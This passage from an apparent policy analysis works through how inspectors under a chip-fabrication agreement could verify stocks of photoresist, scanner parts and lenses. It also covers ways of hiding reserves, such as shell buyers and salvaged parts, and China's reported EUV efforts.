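| Photoresist | Wafer starts, coats per wafer, volume per coat | Fair |
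| Speciality gases | Cylinder weights, machine logs | Fair |
| Seals, rings and other small parts | Machine-hours | Poor, because many firms make them |
| Acids, solvents and other bulk chemicals | Tank levels, wafer starts | Poor |

Parts inside a running machine are hard to check. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with fuel in a working reactor, so they seal the core, accept the operator's list of what is inside, and check the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Inspectors at a fab could likewise seal a laser's cover and read the serial numbers of the parts inside at the laser's next service.

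Photoresist is the most important of the harder cases. If each coat takes 2 millilitres, the fab should use 1,600 litres a month. Suppose it begins a month with 4,000 litres and receives 1,700. It should finish with 4,100, but inspectors find 4,020:

4,000 + 1,700 − 1,600 − 4,020 = 80 litres

The missing 80 litres are 5% of the month's use. The fab may have hidden them, or its machines may have dispensed 2.1 millilitres per coat instead of 2. If inspectors' estimates of use are typically wrong by 3%, or 48 litres, a single gap of this size is weak evidence of diversion.

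Adding up the monthly gaps over a year helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out. The typical error would then be about 166 litres (48 × √12), while a fab that diverted 80 litres every month would be 960 litres short. But if the pumps always deliver 3% more than their settings show, the error grows by the same amount every month, as diversion would, and reaches 576 litres in a year. Inspectors would therefore have to measure what the machines actually dispense.

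### A year's photoresist in one container

Over a year, this fab would use

20,000 × 40 × 2 ml × 12 = 19,200 litres

That is about 19 tonnes, or roughly 5,000 one-gallon bottles. One 40-foot refrigerated container can carry nearly 30 tonnes and has room for the bottles and their packaging.

The figure of 2 millilitres per coat is rough. A dry film 100 nanometres thick on a 300-millimetre wafer has a volume of about 0.007 millilitres. If the liquid is 5% solids, the film needs only 0.14 millilitres of it, so a 2-millilitre dose wastes more than 90%. Some coating machines use less than 1 millilitre by wetting the wafer with solvent first, while thick films can need several. The year's supply would fill half a container at 1 millilitre per coat, and two containers at 4 millilitres, or at 2 millilitres with twice as many coats.

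A hidden reserve would therefore be easy to keep in any cold store for food or medicine, and the building wouldn't look unusual from a satellite. Photoresist is mostly a common solvent, so it is harder to track than uranium and plutonium, which, as Baker notes, are rare and give off radiation. Guards at the fab's gates wouldn't help, because the reserve could stay elsewhere until the state left the agreement.

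Photoresist's short shelf life makes a secret reserve harder to hide, because a government would have to replace it at least once a year, and each purchase would give inspectors another chance to discover it. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing any one secret purchase. If the government buys once a year, they have a 67% chance of noticing at least one purchase in five years. If it has to buy every five months, it makes 12 purchases in that time, and the chance rises to 93%.

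Shelf life also limits how much a fab can stockpile by overstating its use. If it hid 80 litres a month and each bottle had 11 months left, the usable hidden stock would never exceed 880 litres, or about half a month's supply. The fab could get around this by using its oldest hidden bottles and hiding fresh ones in their place. To catch this, inspectors could record every bottle's number and require the fab to return the empties. They would then find bottles in use that the fab had already reported as empty.

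However, a government could instead hide the dry ingredients of photoresist, which last longer. The ingredients for 19,200 litres would weigh only about one to four tonnes, so inspectors should also watch the domestic photoresist makers that have the equipment to blend them.

### Exchanging old parts for new

Exchanging worn parts for new ones would also make parts with serial numbers much easier to account for, because the number of parts in the country would stay constant.

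Suppose a state has 100 scanners, each with a two-chamber laser, and each chamber lasts 18 months. The fleet would use about 133 chambers a year. A ceiling of three months' supply would allow 33 spares on top of the 200 installed, or 233 in total. Inspectors would only have to check that total, not predict how many chambers would fail. This avoids a weakness of the annual licences for Korean-owned fabs, in which officials have to guess how many parts will be needed.

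If the fab had to return the old part before receiving a new one, its machine might stand idle for days. It could instead install a spare immediately and return the worn part within, say, two weeks. The supplier would check the returned part's serial number and wear. Otherwise, the fab could keep the valuable components and return an empty shell, or return a part from a scrapped machine and keep one that still worked. The agreement would also need a small allowance for parts destroyed in fires and accidents.

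Chinese fabs already use some unofficial parts, which would not appear in the original makers' records. Inspectors would have to give these parts their own numbers when the agreement began. An unnumbered part found later would be evidence of a secret supplier or an undeclared stock.

Seals would reduce counting. Inspectors could place spares in a sealed store under a camera, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. If the seal is intact and the camera shows nobody has entered, the last count is still correct. The fab could break the seal in an emergency if it told inspectors immediately and accounted for what it took.

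### What suppliers' records can reveal

Suppliers' records provide a check that the fab doesn't control. The IAEA matches each reported shipment of nuclear material with a reported receipt and sends states the results twice a year. Twice a year would be too slow for a fab with a three-month stock ceiling, so suppliers would have to report monthly.

Matching the supplier's and buyer's records of each delivery would not catch a sale that both left off their books. To find such sales, inspectors would compare a photoresist maker's total output with its sales to all customers. They could also look for buyers that have no coating machines or that order far more photoresist than their machines could use.

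Shipping papers can contradict a government's explanation even years later. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral that can block radiation. Syria later told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to Baker, the shipping documents described it as material for filtering acid. The Syrian agency had also stopped further deliveries after a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor was destroyed.

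Some evidence from AI chips suggests that inspectors would learn more from records than from physical searches. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them, but located the data centres holding only 15%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Epoch AI looked only for large data centres. Scher and Thiergart also expect tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The case for relying on records is even stronger for photoresist, because a container of it is much smaller than a data centre.

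### Protecting trade secrets

The records inspectors need are commercially sensitive. The number of coats per wafer gives clues about a chipmaker's process, and a sudden rise in discarded wafers could reveal a problem that competitors and investors don't know about.

Under IAEA rules, a state can ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors measure what goes in and out but don't need to watch the process itself. At a fab, they could do this for the whole coating and lithography area, counting full chemical bottles going in, empties coming out, and wafers. They would still have to trust the fab's figure for coats per wafer or check it another way.

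The fab could let inspectors check that figure without revealing all its records. Each day, it would give them an encrypted copy of its machine logs. Inspectors would later choose a few days at random and ask the fab to unlock the logs for those days. The fab could not rewrite the logs after learning which days they had chosen, but it could have recorded false data in the first place, so inspectors would also need to test some of the sensors.

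Arms control treaties offer precedents for the visits. Under START I, the host country could escort American or Soviet inspectors, control their travel and examine their equipment, according to Baker. Inspectors could test any equipment the host provided. Chipmakers may still worry more than the people running missile bases did, because an inspector could later work for a competitor. An agreement could bar inspectors from such jobs for several years.

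### How stocks escape the count

The largest gap in verification is supplies bought before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a control system tracks all new AI chips, inspectors only have to find hidden chips made before the agreement began. The same reasoning applies to fab supplies. Photoresist bought before the agreement would mostly expire within a year, but laser chambers, lenses and circuit boards could remain useful for much longer.

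Inspectors could estimate the opening stock by subtracting what the fabs had probably used from suppliers' past sales. But a small percentage error in estimated use could hide many parts. The fleet of 100 scanners would have used about 667 laser chambers in five years. If inspectors could estimate that number only to within 10%, they could miss about 67 chambers, which is six months' supply and twice the ceiling.

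It would help if declarations listed every part's location and serial number, because inspectors could disprove a false list more easily than a false total. The agreement could also let states declare surplus stocks without punishment, provided they moved the stocks abroad or placed them under seal.

Dismantled machines are another source of parts. China has stockpiled 343 immersion scanners, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre processors, according to a report described in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). Inspectors should register retired scanners, witness their scrapping and record what happens to the main parts. They can stop large modules at the gate more easily than bottles. Under Cold War treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept 30 monitors outside certain missile plants in the other country to check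 anything large enough to contain a banned missile.

Shell buyers are companies that order goods on someone else's behalf. A trader might say it was buying for an older fab or a university, then pass the goods on. Russian fabs got ASML parts this way, through small importers. Exporting states could check the buyer's address after delivery. They had this right under the Iran deal but apparently seldom used it. Suppliers of numbered parts could also refuse to sell to traders and install each part themselves in the machine that needed it.

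### Old parts in new machines

A hidden laser chamber can keep a scanner running, and diverted parts can also help build new scanners. The clearest example is China's EUV prototype, which Reuters revealed in December 2025 in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*. Former ASML engineers built it in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, where some worked under false names.

The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed the final buyer. The prototype also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, though Canon said it was not aware of this. Banks regularly auction old chipmaking machines, and Reuters found auctions of ASML lithography equipment in China as recently as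 October 2025. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling components from DUV and EUV machines while a camera filmed each desk.

Some components were much harder to get than others. The prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team could not obtain optics like those from Zeiss.

No public report since December 2025 shows that the prototype has made a working chip. In July 2026, Reuters still described it as years from production. In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its components were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts, about a fortieth as much as ASML's production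 machines, and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Like the UBS analysts, experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV scanner within a decade.

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that a complete EUV machine might be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part designed specifically for one. It also argued that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly be moved or used without the company knowing. The US government has published no evidence. A public register of every EUV scanner's location, checked by inspectors, could quickly settle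 such a dispute, but it would not account for loose parts.

Salvaged parts may matter sooner for DUV scanners. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses probably came from the second-hand market.

Inspectors should therefore track lenses more closely than laser chambers. A missing laser chamber might keep one scanner running for another 18 months, while a missing set of lenses could become part of a new scanner that runs for decades. Under the earlier assumptions about Chinese-made scanners, one such machine could print the finest layers of about 19,000 AI chips a month. Because lenses rarely need replacing, inspectors should immediately investigate any fab that reports losing one.

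### How much hidden stock would matter?

Hidden photoresist would make no difference to a small breakout, because a fab with a legal three-month stock would already have 4,800 litres. The 3,300 or so wafers needed for 100,000 AI chips would take only about 270 litres, or roughly 70 bottles, which inspectors could easily miss.

Hidden stocks matter more for a large build-up. In the main example, a fab with a three-month stock and 30% domestic supply could start 204,000 wafers in two years. Each extra month's supply, about 1,600 litres, would add 20,000 wafers, or around 600,000 AI chips. A hidden three-month supply would raise the total by 29%, to 264,000 wafers, and a hidden nine-month supply would have the same effect as a 12-month ceiling. Inspectors could therefore reasonably aim to detect a hidden three-month supply.

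Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a photoresist reserve that a government had to keep replacing, provided that all the main photoresist makers opened their sales records. A government that chose when to leave the agreement could avoid that risk by buying the whole reserve in one purchase shortly before leaving. Inspectors might notice an order of 4,800 litres within a few weeks if suppliers reported monthly, but if they reported only twice a year, the government could leave before anyone saw the order. Suppliers should therefore report unusually large orders before shipping them.

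Inspectors would be less likely to find photoresist that a domestic plant made secretly, because no foreign seller would have a record of it. They would have to compare the plant's purchases of ingredients with its declared output. Whistleblowers might help, though hiding a container takes far fewer people than running a secret fab. If a tip led to an address, inspectors would need the right to go there at short notice. Some IAEA agreements already allow inspections at almost any location in a country.

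Spare parts bought before the agreement could stay hidden for years. For most DUV parts this would do limited damage, because a government could already take parts from idle scanners. A hidden set of scanner optics would be more dangerous, but the government would still have to build and test a machine around it. That could take years and would involve many more people and suppliers than hiding a cold store full of bottles.
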